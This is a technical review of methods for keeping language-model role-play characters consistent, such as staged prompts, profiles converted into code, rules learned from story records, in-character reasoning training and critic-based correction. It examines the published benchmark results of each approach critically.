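One example is Danny, who arrives at a clinic with clenched fists, wearing sunglasses indoors, and refuses to sit down. His prompt would describe his surface behavior, what he might reveal later, and the motives he never states. A section called the control and logic module contains instructions for the model to count the turns and track the stage of the conversation. A character might begin guarded, then become cooperative and later reflective. The module lists what triggers each change, such as a certain number of turns or something the user does.

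The stages here apply to the character, whereas MathVC's apply to the group. They also make legitimate change easier to recognise, because a developer can check the character's behaviour against the written triggers. Danny is following his profile if he opens up after the trainee has earned his trust, but not if he does so in reply to the first question.

Dror and colleagues also simplify the planning by preferring roles in which the model responds to someone else over those in which it must lead a long conversation, such as the therapist. Danny needs no speaker control because he and the trainee take turns, and the trainee decides what to talk about. This approach wouldn't work for MathVC, because three of the four pupils in a session may be simulated and somebody has to move the discussion along.

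The drawback is that the model has to count the turns, judge whether a trigger has occurred and write Danny's reply all at once. If it loses count or mistakes a polite remark for one that earns Danny's trust, no other component corrects it. A developer could reduce the risk by having an ordinary program count the turns and add the current stage to the prompt, so that the model only has to judge trust and write the reply.

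Naming a stage in the prompt caused the problem in the planner-only version of MathVC, but it may do less harm here because "guarded" describes a manner that the model can keep up throughout the stage. "Execute actions for problem-solving" describes a task, which a model can complete in one reply.

Dror and colleagues tried their full design on two characters, one for practising suicide risk assessment and one for a parenting exercise. They scored the conversations on qualities such as emotional expression and how well the speakers shared a focus of attention, then compared the scores with those of conversations between people. Both characters' conversations scored closer to the human ones than did three existing collections of conversations between people and language models. This comparison measures how natural the whole conversation was. Testing the controller would require recording the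 stage at every turn and checking whether Danny changed when the trainee had given him a reason to.

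## Character traits written as executable rules

Danny's prompt relies on the model to detect the triggers that should make him open up. A codified profile uses a program to detect them instead. It is a profile converted into functions, short pieces of code that take in a scene and return what the character should do in it. Peng and Shang developed the method for fictional characters, whose behaviour, like the surly shopkeeper's, depends on the situation.

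### From a paragraph to a function

Suppose a profile says that the shopkeeper is curt with customers who want help, softens a little with children, and makes a sour joke about one time in five. In the programming language Python, that might become:

```python
def shopkeeper(scene):
    actions = []
    if check(scene, "Is a customer asking for help?"):
        if check(scene, "Is the customer a child?"):
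            actions.append("He helps, but grumbles about it.")
        else:
            actions.append("He answers in as few words as he can.")
    if random.random() < 0.2:
        actions.append("He makes a sour joke.")
    return actions
```

The program is ordinary code except for the check function, which asks a language model a question about the scene. The program compares the scores the model gives to "yes", "no" and "unknown" and picks the answer with the highest score.

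If an old man asks where the candles are, the model should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The function then returns "He answers in as few words as he can", and the model playing the shopkeeper receives that statement with the scene. It might write "Back wall." It doesn't have to read the whole profile and work out which part applies.

Python treats "unknown" like "no" here, so this shopkeeper is curt with anyone whose age the scene leaves out. A developer can avoid this by adding a separate branch for unknown ages.

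Peng and Shang had GPT-4.1 convert each paragraph of a profile into a function, once, before any role-play began. For a profile with N paragraphs, the reply is

r = LLM(s | f₁(s), f₂(s), …, f_N(s), I)

where fᵢ(s) is the set of statements that the function for paragraph i returns. These statements replace the whole profile P in the formula for profile prompting. The functions control what the model reads, but nothing checks what it writes, so the model could still have the shopkeeper walk the old man to the right shelf.

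The researchers also tried converting whole sections, which lost detail, and single sentences. Converting single sentences worked slightly better than converting paragraphs but needed nearly three times as many model runs.

### Predicting what a character did next

Peng and Shang tested the method on their 83 characters and 5,141 scenes, using the NLI score. They used a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play the characters and answer the condition questions because they had noticed that GPT-4 models had memorized scenes from famous series, which would have distorted the results.

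| What the model received | Main characters | Minor characters |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 64.21 | 64.67 |
| Written profile | 65.98 | 65.70 |
| Relevant paragraphs of the written profile | 66.04 | 66.73 |
| Codified profile | 68.38 | 69.87 |

For the third row, a program only checked whether each paragraph was relevant to the scene and passed on the relevant ones unchanged. This barely helped main characters, so most of the gain came from the rules inside the paragraphs rather than from leaving out irrelevant ones.

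The codified profile scored 2.40 points higher than the written one for main characters and 4.17 points higher for minor ones. Each step on the scale is worth 50 points, so these gains are roughly equivalent to moving one scene in 21, or one in 12, up a step. They are small, but the written profile had added only 1.77 and 1.03 points. For the main characters of *A Game of Thrones*, the written profile lowered the score from 64.93 to 61.52, while the codified profile raised it to 67.51. People who compared pairs of replies alongside the original action also preferred the codified version.

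However, some of the gain may come from GPT-4.1's interpretation of the profile rather than from the code. GPT-4.1 had already interpreted the profile for the codified version, while the 8B model had to interpret the written profile by itself. A fairer test would also have included a version of the profile that GPT-4.1 had rewritten as clearer prose.

Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing*, ran the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 playing the characters. Profiles written as code beat text profiles by only 0.26 points for main characters and 0.60 for minor ones. A strong model may be able to find the right part of a text profile without help. But GPT-4.1 scored above 80 with no profile, perhaps partly from memory, which left little room for any profile to raise the score.

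At the other end of the range, Peng and Shang tried a 1B model, about an eighth of the size. Codifying the profile raised its score from 56.00 to 58.43 for main characters and from 59.40 to 62.59 for minor ones. They then trained a separate model, a tenth the size of the 1B model, to answer the condition questions, using 20,759 answers from GPT-4.1 as examples. This checker agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 70.5% of new questions, but it raised the scores further, to 60.21 and 64.25, presumably because the 1B model had been answering many of the questions badly.

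Peng and Shang say that this tiny system approaches the 8B model with a written profile. That is nearly true for minor characters (65.70) but not for main ones (65.98). For both groups, the 8B model did better with no profile. A developer who has to run characters on a phone would still gain from codifying the characters' profiles.

Neither study compared its characters with hand-scripted ones, which game developers have used for decades. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters and found that only seven compared theirs with scripted dialogue or static characters.

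### What gets lost in conversion

A profile often contains exceptions, and exceptions to those. One character in the benchmark reacts differently to insults when they come from his father. In code, each exception becomes a condition nested inside the previous one, as the question about children is nested inside the question about help.

Peng and Shang checked by hand how well GPT-4.1 had converted such passages. The code captured everything the passage said (recall) in 94.0% of cases with one level of conditions, 93.0% with two, 89.5% with three and 81.3% with four. They found only 16 passages with four levels, so one more success would have raised the last figure from 13 out of 16 to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. The decline is still plausible, and a developer can easily check the few deeply nested functions in a profile.

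Some characters did better with the written profile. Peng and Shang compared codified and written profiles for 60 characters. Excluding ties, the codified profile won 81% of the time for Sansa and 68% for Littlefinger, both from *A Game of Thrones*, but only 32% for Winry, a warm-hearted mechanic in *Fullmetal Alchemist*. They conclude that code suits characters with hidden motives and shifting alliances, and that text suits emotionally expressive ones.

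This makes sense, since warmth affects nearly everything a person does and a rule that applies only when triggered may miss it, but the evidence is weak. A win rate of 32% would fit 8 wins in 25 scenes. If the two versions were equally good, about one character in 19 would do that badly by chance, or about three of the 60 characters. The ten worst results also include Stannis, a stern military commander whom few viewers would call expressive.

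A developer can give the model both the text and the code. For minor characters, using both scored 69.96, against 69.87 for code alone, so adding the text did not lower the score.

### Leaving a trait to chance

A line of code draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds the shopkeeper's joke if the number is below 0.2. Writing "he jokes one time in five" in a prompt would be less reliable, because models are bad at following such odds.

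Peng and Shang tested three simple robots: one that plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, one that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and one that adds humour 10% of the time. When the odds were written in the prompt, the first robot played rock too often, the second was too positive and the third joked far too much. All three behaved as intended when the odds were written in code instead.

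The reason is how a model picks its words. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. To do this, the model would have to score A as 7/3 times as likely as B. It answered A in all 200 separate attempts, and switched to B when the researchers swapped the odds. The model apparently treated the likelier option as the correct answer.

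Developers can make a model's choices more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that evens out the odds. If the model's scores for two answers differ by g, then at temperature T

odds of the favoured answer = e^(g/T)

On some tasks the gap g was more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. With a gap of 14, getting odds of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Asking the model to work through a random procedure step by step did not help much either, because the procedure requires a random number. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random number between 1 and 100.

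Yet when Jang and colleagues asked the model to state the probabilities, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They trace part of the problem to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version from each stage, the average distance from the requested odds (0 is a perfect match) rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage.

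GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones vary more. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several recent models flip a nearly fair coin in one language and strongly favour one side in another. A developer who wants specific odds should therefore still make the random draw in code.

Using code to decide at random when the shopkeeper jokes also causes two problems. Each draw is independent, so he makes no jokes in about one in nine ten-reply conversations (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and jokes several times in a row in others. The draw also doesn't depend on the context, so he is as likely to joke with a recently bereaved customer as with anyone else. The developer can fix the first problem by counting the replies since the last joke, and the second by adding a condition so that the draw happens only when a joke would be appropriate.

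Peng and Shang also wrote randomness into the code to explore what a character might do. They generated several replies to each scene and kept the best score. Randomness in the code produced a match with the original action more often than a higher temperature did. This shows that the variations were sensible, but scoring the best of several attempts doesn't measure whether the character took each action as often as it should.

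### Learning the rules from a story

A codified profile can be only as good as the text it comes from, and many characters have no detailed profile. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* starts instead from records of what a character did. Each record pairs a scene with the character's next action. From these pairs, the following procedure builds a tree of rules:

1. A program sorts the pairs into at most eight clusters. To represent a scene, it uses a model's internal state after reading the scene followed by words such as "Thus, Haruhi decides to". Scenes then tend to end up together because they provoke similar behaviour, and not merely because they come from the same episode.
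2. GPT-4.1 reads each cluster and proposes three rules. A rule consists of a question about the scene and a statement about what the character does when the answer is yes.
3. Another model compares the statement with the recorded actions and counts how many support it and how many contradict it.
4. The program accepts the rule, rejects it or splits it, depending on its accuracy.

If E is the number of actions that support the statement and C the number that contradict it, then

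accuracy = E / (E + C)

Actions that do neither do not count. The program first tests the statement on all the pairs, ignoring the question. If the accuracy is at least 0.75, the statement becomes a general trait with no condition. Otherwise the program tests it only on scenes where the answer to the question is yes. It accepts the rule if the accuracy on those scenes is above 0.75 and discards it if the accuracy is below 0.50. If the accuracy falls in between, the program starts a new branch containing only those scenes and repeats the procedure on them.

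Take 200 invented records of the shopkeeper. The last two rows come from the branch that the second row opens.

| Rule | Scenes | Support | Contradict | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rude | 200 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | Not a general trait |
| If a customer asks for help, he is rude | 60 | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | Split |
| If that customer is a stranger, he is rude | 35 | 21 | 3 | 0.88 | Accept |
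| If it is nearly closing time, he offers to help | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | Reject |

The tree now shows that he is rude to strangers who want help, and nobody had to write that in a profile. A branch stops growing when it has fewer than 16 pairs or reaches a depth of four. The program also doesn't open a branch that would keep three-quarters or more of the pairs, because the question would have narrowed them down too little.

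Because the score leaves out neutral actions, the program accepts a rule that fits four actions, contradicts one and has no bearing on 55 others. That rule scores 0.80 based on only five cases. The researchers' results may reflect this problem. When they gave the model only the top-ranked statements for each scene, ranking by the share of all actions fitted, including neutral ones, worked slightly better than ranking by accuracy (60.98 against 60.53).

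During role-play, the program starts at the top of the tree and collects the general traits. It then evaluates the question on each branch, follows every branch where the answer is yes, and passes the collected statements to the model playing the character.

### Better rules, or rules that a program runs

The researchers used the first half of each story to build trees for 45 main characters and the second half to test the trees. They included every action in the plot summaries, even minor ones, so the scores are lower than those on the original benchmark and not comparable with them. Llama-3.1-8B again played the characters.

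It averaged 55.57 with no profile and 60.82 with a tree. A light version of the tree, which uses a very small model to test the rules and answer the questions, averaged 61.01. The researchers also wrote the light tree out as a list of if-then rules for the prompt, and had a model rewrite those rules as a prose profile in the style of a fan encyclopedia. These versions, along with two versions of the fans' own profiles, let the researchers compare the content of a profile with the way the model receives it.

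| How the model received it | Fans' profile | Light tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prose in the prompt | 58.33 | 58.40 |
| If-then rules in the prompt | not tested | 59.82 |
| Rules run by a program | 59.30 | 61.01 |

When the tree's content was written as prose, it scored only 0.07 points higher than the fans' profile. When a program ran the rules, the tree led by 1.71 points. The tree seems to hold better information, but much of it is about when a behaviour applies, and the prose version leaves out most of those conditions.

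Running the if-then rules as a program scored 1.19 points higher than putting the same rules in the prompt. Models do not always follow rules in a prompt. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), which studies predicting changes in an environment rather than playing characters, notes that smaller models frequently ignore them.

The results were different on a second set of stories, where the task is to predict dialogue for 40 members of fictional bands from the Japanese franchise *BanG Dream!*. The fans' profiles averaged about 71.3, while the light tree scored 77.40 as prose, 78.70 as rules in the prompt, and 79.04 when run by a program. Most of the gain therefore came from the tree's content. These trees had only about 28 branching points each, compared with 80, which may have made it easier for the model to keep track of the rules without a program. They were also built from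 dialogue, and rules about how someone talks probably apply in most scenes.

Testing the rules before using them also helped. When the researchers put the rejected rules back into the light tree, its score on the first set of stories fell from 61.01 to 59.52. Limiting the tree to a single level lowered the score to 59.65. Each change lowered the score more than putting the rules in the prompt did.

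A tree can also describe how a character treats one particular person, such as a customer whom an otherwise surly shopkeeper likes. The researchers built separate trees of this kind for nine pairs of characters, including the schoolgirl Haruhi and her classmate Kyon. In scenes where Haruhi responded to Kyon, the score rose from 56.45 to 67.74, and scores improved for all nine pairs.

Guessing the plot raises a model's score on all these measures. The writer of a story picks one of several things a character might believably do, and an equally believable choice can score 50 or even 0. A tree built from the first half of a story may also pick up patterns in the plot as well as the character's habits. To avoid this, the researchers invented 200 opening scenes and let the characters interact for ten turns. Human judges preferred the light tree in 39.0% of cases and the fans' profile in 27.5%,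 and had no preference in the remaining 33.5%. The light tree therefore kept its advantage when there was no plot to match.

Building a tree takes about 40,000 comparisons for each character in the first set of stories. A reduced version that tests only the eight most promising rules needs about 9,000 and still averages 60.4, so it would be the better choice for many developers.

### Turning a persona into numbers

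A rule can also include a number for how strongly a character prefers something. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation (2026)* does this for simulated customers who test other AI systems. For example, one rule makes a customer escalate quickly when blocked if their patience is at most 0.40 and their assertiveness is at least 0.60. The tested systems' success rates differed by 15.8 percentage points between the easiest and hardest customers, so the customers behaved differently, but this does not establish that customers assigned low patience acted impatiently.

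*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) examines how numerical preference weights affect play in PERIL, a war game modelled on Risk. Players place armies, attack neighbouring regions and try to occupy the whole map. Before the game, the language model receives a one-line persona, such as a retired intelligence officer, and the researchers turn that persona into weights for about 40 preferences, such as attacking only with twice the enemy's units. During the game, a program, rather than the language model, scores every legal move by these weights and picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

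The researchers obtained the weights in two ways. In the direct method, the model set each weight itself, from 0 to 100, with 5 as the default. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, rating statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". A program then added points to the preferences that fitted each answer and subtracted them from the opposite ones. If r is a preference's total as a share of the most it could have received, its weight is

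w = 5 + 47.5r when r is above 0

w = 5 + 0.1r when r is 0 or below

The formula as printed lets a weight rise to 52.5 but fall only to 4.9, so a persona can strongly favour a kind of move but can hardly avoid one. This asymmetry may result from a misprint.

Fifty personas played 1,225 games in each run, and Licato and colleagues compared how well each persona did with another model's rating of how strategic it sounded. The rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs when the weights came from GPT-4o's questionnaire answers, and 0.08 and 0.05 when GPT-4o set the weights directly. In one questionnaire run, the top five included a geopolitical strategist and the intelligence officer, but also a person with a fear of throwing things away. A young child laughing at a street performer finished last in that run.

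Han and colleagues found that a character's questionnaire answers revealed little about its behaviour. In PERIL, however, the answers determine the behaviour because a program converts them into moves. PERIL's result suggests that a questionnaire can help build a character even if it is a poor way to test one.

A persona's success in the game is an indirect measure of whether it stays in character. A cautious persona should attack less often, but the study did not report whether it did. For GPT-4o, ratings of risk-taking had almost no correlation with success, but that alone does not show that the personas ignored the trait, because taking risks can either win or lose a game.

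The questionnaire players' final rankings were also less stable, with a correlation of only 0.28 between the two runs, compared with 0.52 for the direct players. The direct players evidently differed from one another in lasting ways that had little to do with how strategic they sounded. Results also varied by model. Llama 3 8B showed a clear link between strategic personas and success in only one of four questionnaire runs. For all three models other than GPT-4o, the questionnaire tended to weight opposite preferences, such as attacking the strongest player and attacking the weakest, more similarly than the direct method did.

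### When the character changes

A decision tree does not change once the program has built it, so a character who reforms halfway through a story will keep following the old rules. A codified profile also stays the same unless somebody edits it, but its functions are easy to edit one at a time.

Peng and Shang automated the editing. After a wrong prediction, a model identifies the function responsible and revises it. For example, one function led to the wrong prediction that Jotaro would punch his way out of the water, and the revised version had him turn to more precise techniques when strength is not enough. They tested this on eight protagonists over all eight seasons of *A Game of Thrones*, with about 246 scenes each. Updating helped both written and codified profiles, and helped the codified ones more. For Tyrion Lannister, updating mattered most in the two seasons after his great victory,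 when his circumstances changed fast.

But the method needs a record of what the character did next. A finished television series provides one after every scene, while a live conversation has no correct answer. The developer would then need some other signal, such as a complaint from the user.

The finite-state machines of Peng and colleagues handle change without such corrections. A finite-state machine lists the conditions, or states, that a character can be in and the rules for moving between them. Mario, for instance, goes from small to super when he gets a mushroom and back when an enemy hits him. A model writes the states and rules from the profile in advance, and a program tracks the current state as the story unfolds. Daenerys, in *A Game of Thrones*, moves between recruiting, conquering and liberating, and the program passes her current state to the functions in her codified profile.

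With GPT-4.1 playing the characters, adding these state machines raised the codified profile's score from 81.36 to 82.65 for main characters and from 83.82 to 84.60 for minor ones. Erasing the state after every step lowered the average over all characters by 1.09 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the state between steps. But the set of states is fixed, and the next state depends only on the current one and the latest event, so a shopkeeper who turns against a customer after a third unpaid bill would need a separate state for each bill.

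A written record is more flexible. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has a model update a hidden list of unresolved tensions and emotional pressure after each scene, and rewrite the character's profile only when something lasting has happened. The unpaid bills could build up in that list without anyone planning for them. But the model has to judge when a change is lasting, and codified rules take that kind of decision away from it. Peng and colleagues tested a simpler method of this kind, in which the model rewrote a character sheet as the story went on. It scored 81.47 for main characters, hardly better than the codified profile alone.

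## Reasoning before a reply and checking it afterwards

Codified rules control what a model reads, but the model still writes its reply in one go. A developer can have the model write out reasoning that the user does not see before it replies, or have a program check the draft afterwards and have it rewritten if it is out of character.

Peng and Shang write the version with thinking as two calls to the model:

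t = LLM(s | P, I_think)

r = LLM(s | P, t, I)

t is the private thinking, I_think is the instruction to think, and the other symbols are as before. For example, before the surly shopkeeper answers "Back wall", the thinking might be that he is tired and wants the old man gone. MathVC's dialogue acts and MRPrompt's steps are short versions of the same idea.

### Whose thoughts are they?

A model asked to think step by step while playing a character often thinks as the Assistant instead. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller of baozi (filled buns) whose profile makes him greedy, arrogant and threatening. An employee asks him whether making money is the definition of success.

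A model trained on ordinary reasoning reasons like someone writing the shop owner's part, rather than like the shop owner. Its reasoning starts with "Okay, the user is asking the boss", then sets out a plan to include some sarcasm and a threat, avoid being too wordy, and check the reply against the character's traits. It also mentions "the reference response", which is probably left over from how the researchers made the model's training examples.

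A second model, trained with the researchers' own method, writes its reasoning in the first person, as the character. In this reasoning, the character feels that the employee is questioning its priorities, recalls a privileged childhood, and decides to answer harshly to avoid showing weakness.

Yet both replies suit the profile, so thinking in the wrong voice does not always put the reply out of character. The first shop owner tells the employee to work harder or find another job, and the second threatens to make him regret asking.

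### Early tests of reasoning in role-play

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 17 models on six benchmarks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. Models trained to reason, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly.

The researchers read cases where reasoning had made Qwen2.5-7B do worse and identified two causes. In "attention diversion", the model focuses on the problem and neglects the role. In "linguistic style drift", the formal style of the reasoning carries over into the reply.

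The clearest loss came on CroSS-MR, a benchmark in which models pick a character's motive from a list. Reasoning lowered the scores of 16 of the 17 models, and Gemma-2-27B's score fell from 65.6% to 42.3%. Style cannot explain this loss, because the models don't write any dialogue for the task. Attention diversion may be responsible, or the scoring program may have had trouble finding the chosen answer in a longer reply.

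The gains are just as hard to interpret. RoleBench, one of the two benchmarks where reasoning helped, counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer. The other, InCharacter, covers only 32 characters. All the models are also old by now, so these results are weak evidence of how well current reasoning models play a part.

### Training the model to think as the character

Tang and colleagues call their method Role-Aware Reasoning. It has two stages, and both change the model's weights.

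The first stage deals with identity. A large reasoning model receives a template that begins "I am", followed by the character's name and profile. The template then prompts the model to write what the character feels, what their experience or opinions suggest, what they want, and what they plan to say. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on the resulting thoughts and replies so that it would produce similar ones without the template.

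The second stage matches the style of thinking to the scene. A character working out a plan should think logically, while one remembering a lost friend should think more vividly. The large model wrote thoughts in both styles for both kinds of scene, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer the style that matched:

loss = −log σ(p_match − p_mismatch)

The two p's are the probabilities that the small model gives to the matching and mismatching versions, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the matching version more likely. The probability of a whole passage is so small that the formula would have almost no effect as printed, so the researchers probably used logarithms of the probabilities.

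The table compares the finished model with several alternatives built on the same Llama model. In CharacterBench, another trained model grades written replies out of 5. SocialBench mostly uses multiple-choice questions about the character and the social situation, and its scores are percentages.

| Model | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies only | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning | 3.57 | 61.1 |
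| The same, with thinking turned off | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| The same, forced to think longer | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 | 65.4 |

In the third row, training on ordinary reasoning raised the CharacterBench score by 0.38, and 0.30 of that gain remained when the model replied without reasoning first. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from the training examples rather than from reasoning before the reply. On SocialBench, about half of the gain remained.

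Tang and colleagues made the model think longer by replacing the marker that ends its thoughts with words such as "wait". On CharacterBench, one score for keeping to the character's attributes fell from 4.14 to 2.58, while the score for moral stability rose from 4.78 to 4.96. Perhaps the model acts more like the well-behaved Assistant when it thinks longer, but they did not test this.

The identity stage seems to matter more than the style stage. Removing the identity stage lowered the CharacterBench score from 3.69 to 3.49, while removing the style stage lowered it to 3.60. The two style prompts were also less distinct than the method's description implies, since the prompt for logical scenes includes "vivid and imaginative" among its options.

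Even after both stages, the model can return to reasoning as the Assistant. When a user asks an astronaut character called Cooper for his life story, its reasoning begins "I am Cooper" but soon mentions what "the user" wants and the need to stay in character. The reply then recites the profile almost line by line, including the odd detail that Cooper does not involve himself in the destruction of Earth.

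### R-CHAR and its long-conversation result

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *R-CHAR*, also train a small model on a larger one's thoughts, but they put more work into choosing the thoughts. They started with 1,426 characters and had a 32B model write scenes for those that had none, at three levels of difficulty. Their program then improved the thinking for each scene as follows:

1. The model writes three versions of the character's thoughts and reply.
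2. A model acting as critic scores each version against criteria written for that character and scene, and the program keeps the best.
3. Another prompt adds a short line to the thoughts that points out something to consider further.
4. The model continues from there, for up to four rounds.

In one scene, a biology professor has to send five students to five habitats. The first thoughts are only about solving the puzzle, but the added lines are about what each student could learn, and the final reply sounds more like a teacher's.

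The researchers kept 1,986 of the best examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The trained model generates its reasoning once and then replies, without a critic or extra rounds. The table shows its SocialBench results as percentages.

| Ability | Qwen2.5-7B | With a step-by-step prompt | R-CHAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's style | 70.76 | 71.11 | 69.97 |
| Character's knowledge | 82.10 | 82.14 | 86.36 |
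| Understanding situations | 57.14 | 58.96 | 57.93 |
| Detecting emotions | 29.24 | 26.12 | 30.63 |
| Memory, short conversations | 66.12 | 62.49 | 62.51 |
| Memory, long conversations | 34.64 | 31.69 | 68.59 |
| Groups, positive | 76.19 | 78.07 | 83.90 |
| Groups, neutral | 67.56 | 67.04 | 63.25 |
| Groups, negative | 58.49 | 56.79 | 53.48 |
| Average | 60.25 | 59.38 | 64.07 |

Nearly all of R-CHAR's improvement in the average score comes from memory in long conversations. Without that measure, the average rises from 63.45 to 63.50. R-CHAR gained on the character's knowledge and on positive group scenes, but it lost about as much on other measures.

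The starting figure of 34.64% is also suspiciously low. Feng and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on SocialBench's long conversations with a step-by-step prompt, and it scored 78.2% in Chinese and 79.7% in English. Qin and colleagues report 31.69% for the same model, test and prompt. The two teams must have run the test differently, perhaps by giving the model different amounts of the conversation. R-CHAR may therefore have fixed a problem that another setup would not have had.

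A blind comparison provides better evidence. Twenty people rated replies to 100 difficult scenes, giving R-CHAR 4.12 out of 5 for consistency with the character and the original Qwen model 3.21. Raters might notice improvements that multiple-choice questions miss. But the researchers did not test the finished model with its thinking turned off, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from thinking and how much from training.

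### How much thinking is useful

R-CHAR's reasoning was usually under 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 often reasoned at greater length without being more accurate. The models and their training differ, so length may not explain this result. Tang and colleagues forced a single model to reason for longer, which is a more convincing test of length, at least for written replies.

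Peng and Shang found much the same when Llama-3.1-8B predicted what fictional characters would do next. Long reasoning did poorly, and in the output they saw the model "overthinking" and adding complications that led it away from what the character would do. Short, targeted reasoning helped when the model already had the statements from a codified profile, probably because the code had already determined which traits applied.

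Thinking should therefore help most when the reply depends on something the model has to work out, such as what the character remembers or how a trait affects a choice. Qin and colleagues give the example of a character who can take $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,500. The gamble is worth $1,250 on average, so a character who goes by expected value should take it, but a cautious one may refuse. R-CHAR made the right choice for both characters in all ten runs, although it might also have done so without thinking. A quick insult or joke requires less working out and leaves more opportunity for the Assistant's voice to intrude.

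Later methods try to improve the thoughts themselves. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) divides them into perceiving the interaction, empathising, and constructing a logical reply. *Character-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for thinking well in character, and that reward is hard to check objectively. In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues also describe the lack of reliable rewards as a main obstacle.

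### Planning a whole day in character

A plan can also cover much more than the next reply. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (Newsham, Hyland and Prince, 2025) describes SANDMAN, a system of simulated office workers meant to keep computer intruders occupied. Each worker needs a believable daily schedule, so the researchers tested whether an assigned personality changes the schedule a model writes.

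In one study, researchers told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine being a person with a given personality, such as an extravert who is "outgoing, energetic, public", and gave it a list of tasks to schedule. They tried high and low levels of each Big Five trait, as well as a prompt with no personality, and collected 500 schedules for each.

Some of the changes make sense. Introverts had about half as many calls and meetings, and more time to reflect. But they also exercised less, and extraverts had no more calls or meetings than workers with no assigned personality. The model tended to schedule every task about once, which left little room for an increase.

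The effect on work is not entirely clear. A task labelled "work" lasted 85.1 minutes on average for highly conscientious workers and 63.9 minutes for those with no assigned personality, but all ten personalities lengthened it, including low conscientiousness. The number of work tasks also varied, and multiplying the average number of tasks by their average length gives a rough daily total.

| Personality in the prompt | Minutes per work task | Work tasks per day | Rough total in minutes |
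|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 1.18 | 75 |
| High conscientiousness | 85.1 | 1.11 | 94 |
| Low conscientiousness | 66.3 | 0.92 | 61 |
| Low openness | 82.3 | 1.18 | 97 |
| Low agreeableness | 78.8 | 1.32 | 104 |

By this measure, conscientiousness has the expected effect, but disagreeable workers schedule the longest hours. A personality in the prompt clearly changes the plan, but the trait doesn't always explain the change. The study covers only the schedule, so it doesn't show whether a conscientious worker who plans 85 minutes of work would then behave differently from the others.

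### Checking and correcting a draft

The simplest check is to have the model criticise and revise its own draft. Qin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, and its SocialBench average fell from 60.25 to 57.49. Memory for long conversations improved, but the score for the character's style fell from 70.76 to 63.26.

*Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Persona Coherence, a system more elaborate than inserting reminders of who the character is during a conversation, because it also tracks how the character feels. For example, a calm character who faces repeated insults might become cold and withdraw. She should not give the same polite answer ten times or suddenly start shouting.

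The system describes a character on three time scales:

- The long-term part contains fixed traits and circumstances.
- The medium-term part contains two numbers from 0 to 10, one for the character's sense of purpose and one for strain.
- The short-term part is a mood from 0, very negative, to 10, very positive.

After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much the event should change each number for this particular character, by at most 2 points either way. For mood, the program calculates

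Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + ΔS

and keeps the result between 0 and 10. If three unpaid bills each lower the shopkeeper's mood by 1.5, it falls from 5 to 0.5. But nothing in the formula brings the mood back to normal with time, so he stays furious until something pleasant happens.

A more basic problem is that the strain number has two opposite meanings. Qi and colleagues define it as the character's capacity to adapt to stress, and in one example it falls as pressure rises. In another example, a high number means the character is overwhelmed. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose one meaning.

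The model writes a reply based on the fixed traits and current numbers, and GPT-4o then acts as a critic. For each trait, the critic gives 1 if the reply shows it, 0.25 if the reply does not show it, and 0 if the reply contradicts it. The program combines these into an identity score L. The critic also scores how well the reply fits the mood (S) and the medium-term state (M). The overall score is

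score = min(L, (S + M) / 2)

so a reply that suits the mood perfectly still fails if it contradicts who the character is.

When a reply scores below 0.6, the corrector takes three replies from similar situations and states of mind from a store of earlier replies that scored at least 0.85. The model then rewrites the failed reply using these as examples, or using only the fixed traits if the store is still empty. The critic scores the new version, which joins the store if its score is high enough.

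One character, Lisa, is an anxious, introverted film-maker who wins a major award. In the first draft, she looks forward to "networking all night". The corrector retrieves replies in which she was happy but worried about flaws in her work. In the new version, she is still delighted but thinks about what she could have done better and plans a quiet dinner with close friends.

### A critic that grades its own work

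Qi and colleagues tested five characters on three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. The average score rose from 0.725 with a fixed profile to 0.920 with the full system, a gain of 26.8%. The gain ranged from 9.6% to 83.7% across combinations of character and model. Tracking the character's state accounted for 84.9% of the average gain, and correcting replies accounted for the other 15.1%.

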